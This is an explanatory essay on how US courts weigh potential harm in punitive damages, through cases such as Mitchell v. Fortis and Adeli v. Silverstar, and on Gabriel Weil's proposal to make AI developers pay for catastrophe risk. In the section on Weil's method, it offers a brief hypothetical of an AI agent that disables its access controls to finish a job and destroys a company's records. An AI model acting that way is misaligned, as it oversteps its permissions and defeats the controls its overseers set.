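The U.S. Supreme Court has never explained how a plaintiff should prove a harm that did not happen, or how likely that harm must have been, so lower courts have had to work this out. They are fairly willing to count money that a plaintiff nearly lost, as long as the evidence supports the sum. They disagree about whether to count the potential death of a plaintiff who came away with minor losses.

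### The cost of a cancelled health policy

Jerome Mitchell of Florence, South Carolina, was seventeen and about to start college when he applied to Fortis for health insurance in May 2001. A year later he tried to give blood, and the Red Cross told him he had screened positive for HIV. Fortis began checking whether he had known about the infection when he applied. Its only evidence was a handwritten note in his doctor's file, which an assistant had misdated by a year. A committee that dealt with 46 cases in about two hours cancelled his policy. The underwriter who had recommended the cancellation turned down an offer of records showing the correct date.

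The jury awarded Mitchell $150,000 for the bad-faith cancellation and $15 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 100 to 1. He might have lost far more if a free clinic, Hope Health, had not treated him. A medical expert testified that without treatment he would develop AIDS in two years and probably die two years after that. Another expert estimated the minimum cost of his lifetime care, and an economist put its present value at $1,081,189.40.

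In *Mitchell v. Fortis Insurance Company*, Chief Justice Toal (2009), writing for the South Carolina Supreme Court, used the economist's figure of $1.08 million as the potential harm. The trial judge had used $6 million, the most the policy could ever have paid out, which made the ratio 2.5 to 1. Toal found the $6 million figure speculative and unsupported by the evidence. She preferred the economist's figure because it was closer to the risk Mitchell had run and was the least that Fortis stood to save by cancelling. That gave a ratio of 13.9 to 1, which the court thought too high, so it cut the award to $10 million, or 9.2 to 1.

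Horvitz & Levy's *South Carolina Supreme Court Cites "Potential Harm" to Support $10M Punitive Damages* (2009) describes the denominator as actual plus potential harm, but Toal divided by potential harm alone. Adding the $150,000 in actual harm would have lowered the final ratio to 8.1 to 1. The reduced award is still 67 times the actual harm, so most of it depends on counting potential harm.

The evidence was much better than in *TXO*, because an economist had discounted the figure to its present value and the jury had heard it. DRI's *Jerome Mitchell v. Fortis Insurance Company* (2009), a brief from an organisation of defence lawyers, still asked for a rehearing because nobody had argued for this measure of potential harm at trial. That is a weaker complaint than O'Connor's in *TXO*, where the jurors had never heard the estimate.

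Fortis also objected that the jury had heard the value of Mitchell's free treatment. Toal saw nothing wrong with this, because a defendant normally gets no credit for help the victim receives from someone else.

Toal's $1.08 million figure covers the cost of keeping Mitchell alive and leaves out the worst possible outcome, his death. If the court had instead counted his death, at a value of, say, $5 million, the jury's $15 million would have been only three times the potential harm. Toal considered the danger of death under reprehensibility and used only treatment costs in the ratio. Her opinion does not explain the choice, but the choice limited the denominator to a sum that an expert had calculated from medical bills.

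### A bargain the buyer had no right to

In California's leading case, *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Company, Inc.* (2005), the plaintiff lost the same argument even though he had a definite figure. Lionel Simon wanted to buy an office building from San Paolo, which falsely told him that it was negotiating only with him and then sold the building to someone else. The jury found that San Paolo committed fraud but that the parties had no binding contract. The California Supreme Court reviewed the jury's verdict of $5,000 in compensation and $1.7 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 340 to 1.

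Simon claimed to have lost a bargain worth $400,000. According to a Federalist Society commentary, this was the difference between his appraised value of the building and the price he was going to pay. The state Court of Appeal added the $400,000 to the harm, which lowered the ratio to about 4 to 1, and upheld the award. Horvitz & Levy explain that the court presumed the jurors had based the punitive damages on this lost profit, and thought it had to defer to that implied finding.

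The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and cut the award to $50,000, ten times the actual harm. It held that the Court of Appeal should not have deferred to a finding the jury never made. This holding is close to O'Connor's position in *TXO*.

The missing contract was a bigger problem for Simon because San Paolo had no legal duty to sell him the building and could honestly have sold it to someone else. The fraud cost him the $5,000 he had spent relying on San Paolo's promises, but it did not deprive him of a profit he had any right to. In a draft jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California (2007), which oversees the state's model instructions, tells judges to leave out potential harm where compensatory damages are the "true measure" of the harm, and cites Simon's lost bargain as the example.

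Simon's case also differed from TXO in that he did lose the building, while Alliance kept its royalties because TXO's scheme failed. If Simon could have counted the $400,000 anyway, any plaintiff who failed to prove part of a claim could still use that part to increase the denominator of the ratio.

Horvitz & Levy summarise the court's rule as allowing potential harm that the defendant could foresee and that was "likely to occur". The Federalist Society commentary describes a stricter rule that allows actual and likely harm but excludes potential harm. The two descriptions probably differ only in wording, since a likely harm that never happened is still a potential one. The foreseeability requirement helps with the fair notice problem that troubled the justices in *TXO*, because a careless defendant does not have to pay for a disaster he had no reason to expect.

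### Ruining an insurance broker

In *Bert Co. v. Turk*, a Pennsylvania insurance broker called Northwest sued Matthew Turk, companies in the rival First National group and others over a joint effort to take its business. The jury awarded $250,000 in compensation and a total of $2.8 million in punitive damages against the defendants. The Superior Court, an intermediate appeal court, found that First National had aimed to weaken Northwest until it could no longer function.

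The Superior Court therefore counted what Northwest would have lost if it had gone out of business. According to the law firm Babst Calland, the judges valued the rest of the company at $9.15 million and added the $250,000, for a total of $9.4 million. That made the punitive damages 0.3 times the harm instead of 11.2 times. Babst Calland notes that the judges calculated this "on a cold record", meaning from the papers, without hearing witnesses.

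In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members often face such lawsuits, asked the state's Supreme Court to reject this approach. It argued that potential harm lets judges "boost" the denominator until the ratio no longer looks shocking. It proposed that courts count potential harm only in rare cases where the actual harm was minimal because something had thwarted the defendant, and only if the plaintiff had presented the potential harm to the jury. The trial judge in *Bert* had called the value of the business that stayed with Northwest "unknowable".

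The second proposal is sensible, and it would have helped in *TXO*. The first is harder to defend. Suppose two companies each try to ruin a rival worth $10 million. One fails at once and does $1,000 of damage, while the other does $250,000 of damage before it fails. Under the Chamber's rule, a court could count the $10 million only against the first company, although the second came closer to succeeding. The Chamber can reply that $250,000 of damage is enough to support a serious punishment without counting losses that never happened, but it also wanted to limit that punishment to $250,000.

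In 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirmed the award, holding that on the facts of this case a court could properly consider the potential harm that was "likely to occur" from the defendants' joint conduct. The court had granted review in *The Bert Company v. Turk, M* (2022) to consider whether a judge could use speculative potential harm to justify an award after the fact, especially when the plaintiff had given the jury no evidence of it. By affirming, the court seems to have left judges more freedom than judges in California have. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2023) reports that the Pennsylvania court also refused to presume that ratios above 9 to 1 are unconstitutional.

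The ruling on potential harm may not have decided the case, because the court also calculated a separate ratio for each defendant, and all of those ratios were already 6 to 1 or lower. A separate opinion in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *The Bert Company v. Turk, Aplts* (2023) pointed out that, for per-defendant ratios, a judge cannot accurately divide potential harm among several defendants without a specific jury finding. It suggested that a court using potential harm might do better to compare it with the total punitive damages.

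Discounting for probability would have made little difference here. Even if the defendants had only a one in a hundred chance of destroying Northwest, the expected loss would have been $91,500. Adding that to the $250,000 lowers the ratio for the whole judgment from 11.2 to 1 to about 8.2 to 1. When the actual harm is substantial and the ratio is barely in double digits, a remote danger is enough to bring the ratio down to single digits.

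### Thirteen stray cattle

A Texas rancher made a looser version of the argument. Thomas Bennett and a corporation he ran sold thirteen cattle that had strayed from Randy Reynolds's herd. *Texas Supreme Court Offers Exemplary Damage Guidance* (Barletta and Wooley, 2010) reports that Reynolds won $5,327.11 in actual damages, plus punitive damages of $250,000 against Bennett and $1 million against the corporation. The ratios of punitive to actual damages were 47 to 1 and 188 to 1.

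At oral argument in *Bennett v. Reynolds* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2009), Reynolds's lawyer, David Keltner, told the justices to judge the ratio by the potential harm. He pointed out that Bennett had accused Reynolds of stealing cattle and had offered to pay witnesses to help prove it. Keltner seems to have meant that Reynolds could have faced criminal prosecution, though he gave no figure for what that would have cost.

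The court found both awards excessive. According to Barletta and Wooley, it based this on how blameworthy Bennett was and how much Reynolds had actually lost, not on potential harm. The justices considered Bennett's bribes and threats only when assessing reprehensibility. They thought even a 4-to-1 ratio would be hard to justify, because it would leave no room for heavier punishment in worse cases. Their examples of worse cases included conduct that endangers "a large segment of the public", so in Texas a danger to many people may justify a higher ratio even if it cannot increase the denominator.

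### A Ferrari with a fuel leak

Hamid Adeli of Virginia bought a used 2007 Ferrari for $90,000 from Silverstar, an Arkansas dealership. Before the sale, Silverstar had a certified Ferrari dealer inspect the car. A service adviser there testified that he told Silverstar's salesman, Michael Slone, that the exhaust headers were cracked and needed replacing. Exhaust headers carry hot gas away from the engine and help keep it out of the cabin. Slone declined the repair, did not mention it to Adeli, and told him the car was "turnkey".

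Adeli collected the car from a dealer a few miles from his home and drove back with his eight-year-old daughter. They smelled fuel on the way, and the smell was strong by the time he parked in his garage. Mechanics found a fuel leak as well as the cracked headers, and a second repair shop found that the car needed about $30,000 in repairs. Silverstar refused to take the car back.

A jury awarded Adeli $20,201 in compensation and $5.8 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 287 to 1. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $500,000, a ratio of about 25 to 1. Both sides appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas and six other states. Silverstar wanted a single-digit ratio, and Adeli wanted the $5.8 million award restored.

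Adeli's lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2019) argued that any proper review had to consider the physical injury and death that Silverstar's conduct might have caused. At trial, Ferrari technician Joseph Easton testified that the passengers could have breathed in harmful gas without knowing it, and that with the fuel leak so close, the car "could instantly ignite". If a court valued Adeli's potential death at $10 million, the jury's award would be a little over half the potential harm.

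Grasz (2020), writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Adeli v. Silverstar Automotive, Inc*, accepted that potential harm can justify an otherwise excessive ratio. "But we cannot let the imagination run wild," he wrote. He required "some reasonable likelihood" that the harm might actually have occurred. Easton had said what could happen but not how likely it was, and Grasz did not think the judges could infer the odds from the rest of the evidence. On appeal, Adeli cited articles and official reports about the danger, but the court struck them because the jury had never seen them.

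Grasz chose *Gore*'s wording about the harm "likely to result" over its wording about the harm from a successful plan. He also relied on *Pulla v. Amoco*, an earlier Eighth Circuit decision about the harm that would "likely" have followed from the danger in the defendant's actual conduct.

"Reasonable likelihood" is not a precise standard. It probably does not mean more likely than not, because Grasz asked only for a reasonable likelihood that the harm "might" have occurred. He did not need to be more exact, since Adeli had not proved any probability of harm. A plaintiff whose expert put the risk of fire at 5 percent would still not know whether that was enough.

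If a death is valued at $10 million, Adeli would have had to show about a 6 percent chance of dying to bring the ratio for the jury's full $5.8 million award down to 9 to 1 on the basis of expected harm. For the $500,000 award, he would have needed only about a one in 280 chance. It is hard to believe that a four-mile drive had a 6 percent chance of killing him, so discounting the potential harm by its probability would probably also have defeated the jury's award.

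Grasz's choice to measure the danger over "Adeli's short drive home" is questionable, because Adeli would have kept driving if Silverstar's deception had worked for longer. If each trip carried a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal fire, the expected harm would be $2,000 for one trip. Over 200 trips, the chance would rise to about 4 percent and the expected harm to nearly $400,000. With actual damages added, the ratio of punitive damages to harm would be about 14 to 1 for the jury's award and only 1.2 to 1 for the reduced one.

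*TXO* supports the longer period, because Stevens looked at what would have happened if the scheme had worked. *Pulla*'s emphasis on actual conduct favours the single drive. The smell also matters, because it made the leak obvious within a few miles, and a buyer is unlikely to ignore fuel fumes for 200 trips. A careful court would have to consider both how great the danger was on each trip and how long it was likely to last.

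### How 25 to 1 survived

Grasz refused to count death or injury but still upheld a ratio of about 25 to 1. He relied mainly on *Grabinski v. Blue Springs Ford Sales* (2000), in which the Eighth Circuit had approved a combined ratio of 27 to 1 for fraud in the sale of a used vehicle. Silverstar therefore had notice that cheating a buyer could be expensive. Grasz added that a rigid single-digit limit might turn fraud into "a calculable business decision".

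*Grabinski* involved five defendants, while Silverstar was one company. If each of the five was liable for the buyer's whole loss, the method in *Bert* would give an average ratio of about 5 to 1 per defendant, and the case would offer much less support for 25 to 1 against a single defendant. Judge Stras, who agreed with the result because precedent seemed to require it, complained that Adeli might have been limited to a single-digit ratio if Silverstar had sold him anything other than a used car, and thought the exercise felt like "judicial alchemy".

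In *Eighth Circuit Okays 25:1 Ratio In Fraud Case*, Mayer Brown, a law firm that usually argues for lower awards, approved of both halves of the decision. The firm thought the ratio acceptable because the fraud was deliberate and affected safety, the compensation only took away Silverstar's gain, and Adeli was lucky to discover the problem so soon. The danger to Adeli therefore still had some influence, since Grasz had also found, when assessing reprehensibility, that Slone was at least indifferent to it. But it raised the limit far less than counting a death would have.

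A court can reach a similar result when the harm is small and hard to measure. Goldman and Levin describe *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, in which the Seventh Circuit upheld punitive damages of more than 37 times the $10,000 compensation for guests in a hotel room with bedbugs. Without needing to consider potential harm, Judge Posner reasoned that much of the actual harm was emotional and that punitive damages set at a small multiple of that harm would not be an effective remedy.

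### Courts that counted the danger

Fifteen years before *Adeli*, the Missouri Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion about potential harm in a very similar case, *Krysa v. Payne* (2005). Emmett and Terri Payne had sold Frank and Shelly Krysa a used truck that they knew or should have known was unsafe. The jury awarded $18,449.53 in actual damages and $500,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 27 to 1, and the court upheld the award. According to Goldman and Levin, the judges acknowledged that the actual harm was only economic but thought the potential harm was much higher because the truck was "a significant safety risk".

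The buyers in the two cases lost almost the same amount and ended up with the same punitive damages. The state court upheld the Krysas' award partly because of the harm that might have happened on the road, while the federal court allowed Adeli's because of an earlier case about used cars. Missouri is in the Eighth Circuit, so a buyer there may face a stricter approach to potential harm in federal court than in state court.

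Courts have also counted the risk of death in drunk-driving cases. In *Craig v. Holsey* (2003), the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld $200,000 in punitive damages on $8,801 in compensation, nearly 23 to 1, because the plaintiff "could have died". In *Strenke v. Hogner* (2005), a Wisconsin appeal court upheld $225,000 on $2,000, or 112.5 to 1. It reasoned that the ratio would have been 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 if the plaintiff had been less lucky. That implies potential harm of roughly $112,500 to $225,000, which is very low for a death but plausible for a serious injury.

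The Georgia and Wisconsin judges counted the danger a drunk driver created, even though drunk drivers do not usually intend to hit anyone. Grasz likewise did not reject Adeli's claim on the ground that Silverstar had not wanted the Ferrari to catch fire. A plaintiff can therefore make a respectable argument that potential harm covers recklessness as well as deliberate schemes, although no U.S. Supreme Court decision settles the question.

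Judge Andrews, dissenting in part in *Craig*, objected that almost any case of real physical injury could also be said to involve a risk of death. Goldman and Levin agree with him, and a Texas appeals court took a similar view in *Texas Moto-Plex v. Phelps* (2006). An injured motocross rider defended his $75,000 in punitive damages by pointing out that he could have been hurt more seriously, as another rider was, but the court refused to uphold the award on that ground.

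Andrews's objection is a good one against *Craig*, where the opinion moves from "could have died" to a much larger harm without discussing the odds. A broken arm in a car crash might have been a broken neck, and if that possibility always counts, the ratio will almost never limit awards for physical injury. Courts could answer the objection without ignoring danger altogether by counting it only where evidence shows that the plaintiff faced an unusually high risk, which is roughly what Grasz asked for.

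### What a plaintiff has to prove

These courts assigned a dollar amount to potential financial loss but rarely to physical danger. The table lists the award each court reviewed and the amount that remained after review.

| Case | Actual harm | Potential harm claimed | Award reviewed | Ratio to actual harm | Ratio to potential harm | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitchell* | $150,000 | $1.08 million (accepted) | $15 million | 100 to 1 | 13.9 to 1 | $10 million |
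| *Simon* | $5,000 | $400,000 (rejected) | $1.7 million | 340 to 1 | about 4 to 1 | $50,000 |
| *Bert* | $250,000 | $9.4 million, including actual harm | $2.8 million | 11.2 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | $2.8 million |
| *Adeli* | $20,201 | Death or injury, no figure (rejected) | $5.8 million | 287 to 1 | none | $500,000 |
| *Krysa* | $18,450 | Road accident, no figure (accepted) | $500,000 | 27 to 1 | none | $500,000 |
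| *Craig* | $8,801 | Death, no figure (accepted) | $200,000 | 23 to 1 | none | $200,000 |
| *Strenke* | $2,000 | Worse injury, rough range only (accepted) | $225,000 | 112.5 to 1 | 1 or 2 to 1 | $225,000 |

Without a figure for the potential harm, a court cannot calculate a ratio to it. The judges in *Krysa* and *Craig* instead used the danger as a reason to tolerate a high ratio to actual harm, much as Stevens had in *TXO*. This approach is easier for a plaintiff, who does not have to value a life or find an expert on probability, but it makes the outcome hard to predict. Two judges who agree that a truck was dangerous may disagree widely about what multiple of $18,450 the danger justifies.

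Shernoff's *Develop Evidence of "Potential" Harm* advises plaintiffs' lawyers to start collecting data on potential harm before trial and hire an economist to estimate the loss. Its example is a plaintiff with $50,000 in actual damages and $10 million in potential damages, for whom a 9 to 1 limit would allow $90 million in punitive damages instead of $450,000. The article also recommends estimating the harm to other victims, but after *Philip Morris v. Williams* a court may not include that harm in the ratio's denominator.

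A plaintiff needs evidence of likelihood as well as an economist's total. Mitchell's medical expert explained what would probably happen to him without treatment and how soon, while Adeli's technician described only what a cracked header could do. A plaintiff like Adeli would need an expert to estimate how often cars with that defect catch fire and how often the people inside die. For rare accidents those figures may not exist, and under the "reasonable likelihood" test their absence counts against the plaintiff, even when the defendant knew more about the danger than anyone else.

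The harm must also be the plaintiff's own. Adeli's daughter sat next to him on the drive home, but she was not a plaintiff, so her possible death could not have increased the denominator. Grasz did not have to decide this, because he thought injury to either of them too speculative. But he quoted *TXO*'s remark about "possible harm to other victims" without mentioning the limit in *Williams*, so the Eighth Circuit's opinion is a poor guide on this point. Toal was more careful, allowing the jury to hear about the 45 other cases at the Fortis committee's meeting only because they showed that the committee could have spent no more than about three minutes on Mitchell.

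Even if courts do not require intent, it makes potential harm easier to prove. A company that sets out to take a certain sum or destroy a certain rival has more or less defined the potential harm. When a defendant was reckless, the court must work out both how bad the accident might have been and how likely it was. In their survey, Goldman and Levin found that when the actual or potential harm was larger, courts typically upheld double-digit ratios only under one of *Campbell*'s exceptions or where something had stopped a harmful scheme before it could succeed.

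The homeowner with the defective boiler could prove most of this. The $500,000 loss would have been his own, the contractor's boiler would have caused it, and a fire expert could testify that one such fire in ten takes hold. That would probably be more than enough in Georgia or Missouri. In California he would have to persuade a court that a 10 percent danger is "likely to occur", and in the Eighth Circuit that it is at least a reasonable likelihood.

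If he succeeded, a court might well count the whole $500,000 rather than the expected $50,000. Toal counted the full cost of Mitchell's treatment, and the Superior Court in *Bert* counted the full value of Northwest's remaining business, without reducing either for the chance that the loss would never happen. These judges considered probability when deciding whether to count a potential harm, but they did not multiply the amount of the harm by its probability.

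## Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge AI developers for catastrophe risk after a smaller harm

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, its developer should pay for the catastrophes the developer risked. He would use potential harm to set the punitive award, whereas plaintiffs in the cases so far used it to defend awards that juries had already made.

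Weil starts from the fact that nobody could collect damages for the worst disasters. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explained that human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a lesser disaster might leave no working courts. If an AI system killed a million people, the courts might survive, but the judgment would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damages unpaid.

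A developer in this position has too little reason to be careful. Weil's example is a system with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of earning its developer $100 billion, for an expected gain of $50 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The developer would still profit on average from taking the risk, even though the expected loss to the world is $30 billion more than the developer's expected gain, without counting future generations.

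Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains that a company treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to its assets, so it is likely to neglect precautions that help only in the worst accidents. His example is a nuclear power plant whose owner could pay for an extra concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would matter only if the core ruptured, and a rupture would cost far more than the owner is worth, with or without legal liability.

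### How Weil would calculate the award

Under Weil's proposal, when an AI system causes a harm the developer can pay for, the jury would award compensation as usual, then add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. In his example, a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. Weil would divide this $81 billion among the cases in which courts can collect damages. If the developer could expect 100 such cases, the punitive damages in each would be $810 million.

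Whether a plaintiff could collect the punitive award depends heavily on the number of small cases. Weil says insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, so if only one small case ever arose, the plaintiff probably could not collect $81 billion, and the award would have the same collection problem it is supposed to solve.

The jury would ask how much risk the developer should have seen when it trained and released this system, and would not have to decide how likely AI in general is to destroy humanity. The way the system failed is some evidence of what the developer should have seen, but Weil warns against giving it too much weight, because the developer did not know in advance that the system would fail this way.

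Weil would also assign more of the punitive damages to cases where preventing the smaller harm would have made the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a customer service chatbot libels someone. A simple filter would have stopped it, but would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Now suppose an AI agent disables the controls on its access to other computers in order to finish a job, and wrecks a company's records. Preventing that would probably mean building systems that respect such limits, which should also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

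One simple way to divide the charge is in proportion to how much having fewer cases of each kind would reduce the uninsurable risk. Suppose that risk amounts to $90 million in expected harm, and the developer can expect ten agent cases and ten libel cases. If halving the agent cases would cut the risk by 40 percent and halving the libel cases would cut it by 5 percent, the charge for an agent case should be eight times the charge for a libel case. That comes to $8 million for each agent case and $1 million for each libel case.

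This weighting is meant to keep developers from eliminating small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil conceded in an online reply to a reader that the prospect of liability could lead companies to do this. Shavell's example of the concrete shell shows how hard the problem is to avoid. The shell does not prevent small accidents, so the owner would benefit from building it only if a jury lowered the punitive award after a small accident because of it.

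Weil's method also needs a threshold above which a harm counts as uninsurable. Weil used $1 trillion in his paper, but in the interview he suggested starting lower and letting developers prove that they can insure for more. If a developer had a $100 billion policy, only risks of harm above $100 billion would count toward punitive damages. To avoid charging the developer twice, a court should probably count only the part of the loss above the policy limit, which would be $900 billion for a $1 trillion disaster.

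### Why economists usually leave potential harm out

For ordinary accidents, economists have a strong objection to charging defendants for harm that did not happen, because a defendant who pays for all the harm they cause already bears the full expected cost.

Suppose a type of accident does $1 million of harm 10 percent of the time and $10,000 the other 90 percent. The expected harm of an accident is 0.1 × $1 million + 0.9 × $10,000, or $109,000. A company that pays the actual harm each time also pays $109,000 on average, so it has reason to spend up to that amount to avoid an accident. If courts charged the full $1 million every time, the company would pay, on average, about nine times the harm it caused.

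Overcharging also causes problems. Shavell describes a construction firm that is almost certain to do some damage when it blasts rock. If the firm must pay for more harm than it causes, it may switch to a more expensive method even when blasting is better for society.

Discounting for probability only partly solves this. The contractor with the defective boiler does $10,000 of damage in nine fires out of ten and $500,000 in the tenth, an average of $59,000 per fire. If he pays for that damage plus $50,000 of expected harm after each small fire, he pays an average of $104,000. As long as he can afford to replace the houses that burn down, courts don't need to charge him for the other houses to deter him.

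Shavell notes that a court could charge expected harm after every accident, regardless of the actual harm. In the first example, the company would pay $109,000 each time, which would give it the right incentives. He thinks charging actual harm is usually better, because it is easier to determine and because charging expected harm would leave victims of the worst accidents with less than they lost. Either method gives the right incentives if courts use it consistently, but companies are overcharged when courts use potential harm after mild accidents and actual harm after severe ones.

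Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm he caused. Bhole and Wagner (2009), in *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages*, call it the "received view" in economics that punitive damages should not depend on potential harm, although several studies have found that juries and courts do consider it.

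### When nobody can collect for the worst outcome

The objection assumes that the defendant will pay if the worst happens. Suppose instead that the $1 million accident would leave the company with nothing to pay its victims. The company then pays an average of $9,000, for the small accidents only, and the other $100,000 of the expected cost goes unpaid.

To recover the $100,000 from the small accidents, a court has to divide it by 0.9, because only nine accidents in ten are small. That gives punitive damages of about $111,000 in each small case, roughly 11 times the actual harm. The table compares this with the other methods.

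| What the company has to pay | After a $10,000 accident | After a $1 million accident | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm, always collected | $10,000 | $1 million | $109,000 |
| Undiscounted potential harm every time | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm every time | $109,000 | $109,000 | $109,000 |
| Actual harm, with nothing collected after the large accident | $10,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
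| Actual harm plus punitive damages for the uncollectable loss | about $121,000 | $0 | $109,000 |

The last row applies Weil's reasoning, which restores the average to $109,000. The charge is also much smaller than the undiscounted $1 million.

In general, if p is the chance of the large loss, U the part of that loss nobody can collect, and S the harm in the small case, the punitive damages should be pU ÷ (1 − p), and the ratio to actual harm is that amount divided by S. If the company could pay $200,000 after the large accident, U would fall to $800,000 and the ratio to about 9 to 1. The right ratio therefore depends on the size and odds of the uncollectable loss, and the formula does not limit it to single digits. Calandrillo (2012) thinks a ceiling of ten times compensatory damages "makes zero sense" economically. His criticism fits this example well, although the U.S. Supreme Court has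 never made ten a fixed ceiling.

Weil's proposal resembles Polinsky and Shavell's rule, because a developer that is bankrupt or destroyed after a catastrophe escapes liability for most of the harm. The Campbells made a similar argument against State Farm, saying that only one case in 50,000 led to punishment. But they wanted State Farm to pay for similar harms it had already done to other customers, while Weil wants a developer to pay for a different and much larger harm that may never happen.

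The same reasoning supports Tribe's incentive argument in *TXO*, since a company whose scheme succeeds will probably never have to pay for what it took. Polinsky and Shavell mention a separate reason for punitive damages, which is to take away illicit gains from malicious acts. This reason fits *TXO* better than it fits a careless contractor or an AI developer.

Bhole and Wagner found another exception to the standard view. The best multiple does depend on potential harm if courts allow lower multiples when actual harm is larger, as they roughly have since *Gore* and *Campbell*.

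An example with the same accidents shows how this can happen. Suppose that the company can always pay but is held liable for only one accident in five. Its average payment would match the harm if it paid five times the harm each time it was held liable, so a small accident should then cost it $50,000. But if courts limit punitive damages to 1 to 1 after a large accident, the company pays $2 million in only one large case out of five, an average of $40,000 over all accidents. To make up for this and bring its average payment to $109,000, each small case in which it is held liable would have to cost it about $383,000 instead of $50,000.

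In *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, Hylton and Miceli (2002) warn against applying such multiples mechanically to civil lawsuits. Larger damages make the defendant bear more of the cost but also attract more lawsuits, and a court has to balance the two. Weil's awards would presumably attract many lawsuits. If 200 people sued instead of the expected 100, and the court still awarded each of them $810 million, the developer would pay twice the intended total.

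### What the law would have to change

Weil's proposal goes well beyond current law, which generally requires malice or recklessness before a jury may award punitive damages. He would remove that requirement, because even a careful developer may create a risk that nobody will ever pay for. He would also have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove negligence. In his magazine article *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to the existing rule for people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger.

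Removing the malice requirement would raise a constitutional problem, because reprehensibility is the first guidepost. A developer that took every reasonable precaution has not behaved reprehensibly, yet on Weil's theory it might owe hundreds of millions of dollars. Polinsky and Shavell recognise a general tension between deterrence and the law's emphasis on reprehensibility. After *Williams*, a jury also may not directly punish a defendant for harm to nonparties, who would make up most of a catastrophe's victims.

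Colby's idea of extra damages that are not meant as punishment might suit Weil's purpose better. Weil wants to make developers bear a cost, and calling that cost punitive invites judges to ask how blameworthy the developer was. But a court might still treat these damages as punishment if a developer had to pay thousands of times the plaintiff's loss.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, first objects that the proposal is an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate the Due Process Clause and would require a major change across all of tort law. He cites nine pages of Weil's own paper for the constitutional risk. Weil has also written that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from injuries that might have happened or risks that never materialised.

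This is slightly overstated, because Stevens counted royalties that Alliance never lost, and Toal counted treatment that Mitchell never had to buy. But Weil is right that he is asking for something new. These judges used potential harm to decide whether an award was too large. None told a jury to calculate an award from the probability of a disaster, and none counted a danger to the whole public in the ratio.

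Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, write a formula into the statute and announce the rule before the first accident. This would largely resolve the fair notice problem, which courts are less able to do because they have to wait for a case. But the Due Process Clause also applies to state statutes, so its limits on excessive awards would remain.

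Weil has kept punitive damages in his proposal. When Harvard (2026) announced his talk there in February, it listed them alongside strict liability and a requirement that developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

### Trout's other objections

Trout also doubts that courts will find enough small harms closely related to uninsurable risks. This is probably the most serious practical problem, and Weil largely accepts it. He has said that his framework would not work well if developers expected few warning shots, meaning smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award damages. Weil also doubted that any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks.

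Trout's third objection is that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and ignore much of the available information. Weil had already answered a similar concern in the AXRP interview. He expects each side to call experts, and he thinks a rough estimate is good enough because developers respond to what they expect to pay. If one jury awards $200 million too much and another awards $200 million too little, the expected payment does not change.

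That answer works for deterrence if there are many cases and the errors cancel out. It is less convincing if there are only two or three cases, or if juries tend to err in the same direction. It also does little for the developer that receives the high verdict. Due process protects each defendant separately, so an undercharge in someone else's case does not make an excessive award fair.

A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a checklist of ways an AI accident resembled the start of a disaster that could kill everyone, with punitive damages rising steeply for each item that applied. Weil thinks that formula is arbitrary. It gives every item the same weight, and many items are matters of degree, so jurors would still have to use their judgment. He would accept a formula if its inputs were easier to estimate than those in his own, but he does not think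 anyone has one yet.

Finally, Trout fears that punitive damages for a related risk would give developers a noisy signal about what to fix. They might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research. Weil sees some of this vagueness as an advantage, because the government does not have to know which precautions will work. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against three writers who wanted tort law mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

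Another difficulty is that developers who do not believe in catastrophic risk may not expect a jury to believe in it either. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would require a developer to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover. Insurers are usually more cautious than their customers. For this to work on uninsurable risk, the policy would have to cover punitive damages as well as compensation.

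### Government insurance as an alternative

Trout would require any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power to pay the government a fee in advance for each training run. In return, the government would cover the losses from a disaster. The fee would reflect the estimated risk, so developers would pay for the danger even if no small accident ever happened, which avoids the problem of scarce warning shots. The punitive damages ratio would not apply either, because no jury would award the money.

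The hard part is estimating the risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm each disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a payment method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts predicted that 10 percent of them would put the risk at one in 1,000, and 25 percent did, those who chose that answer would get a larger payment.

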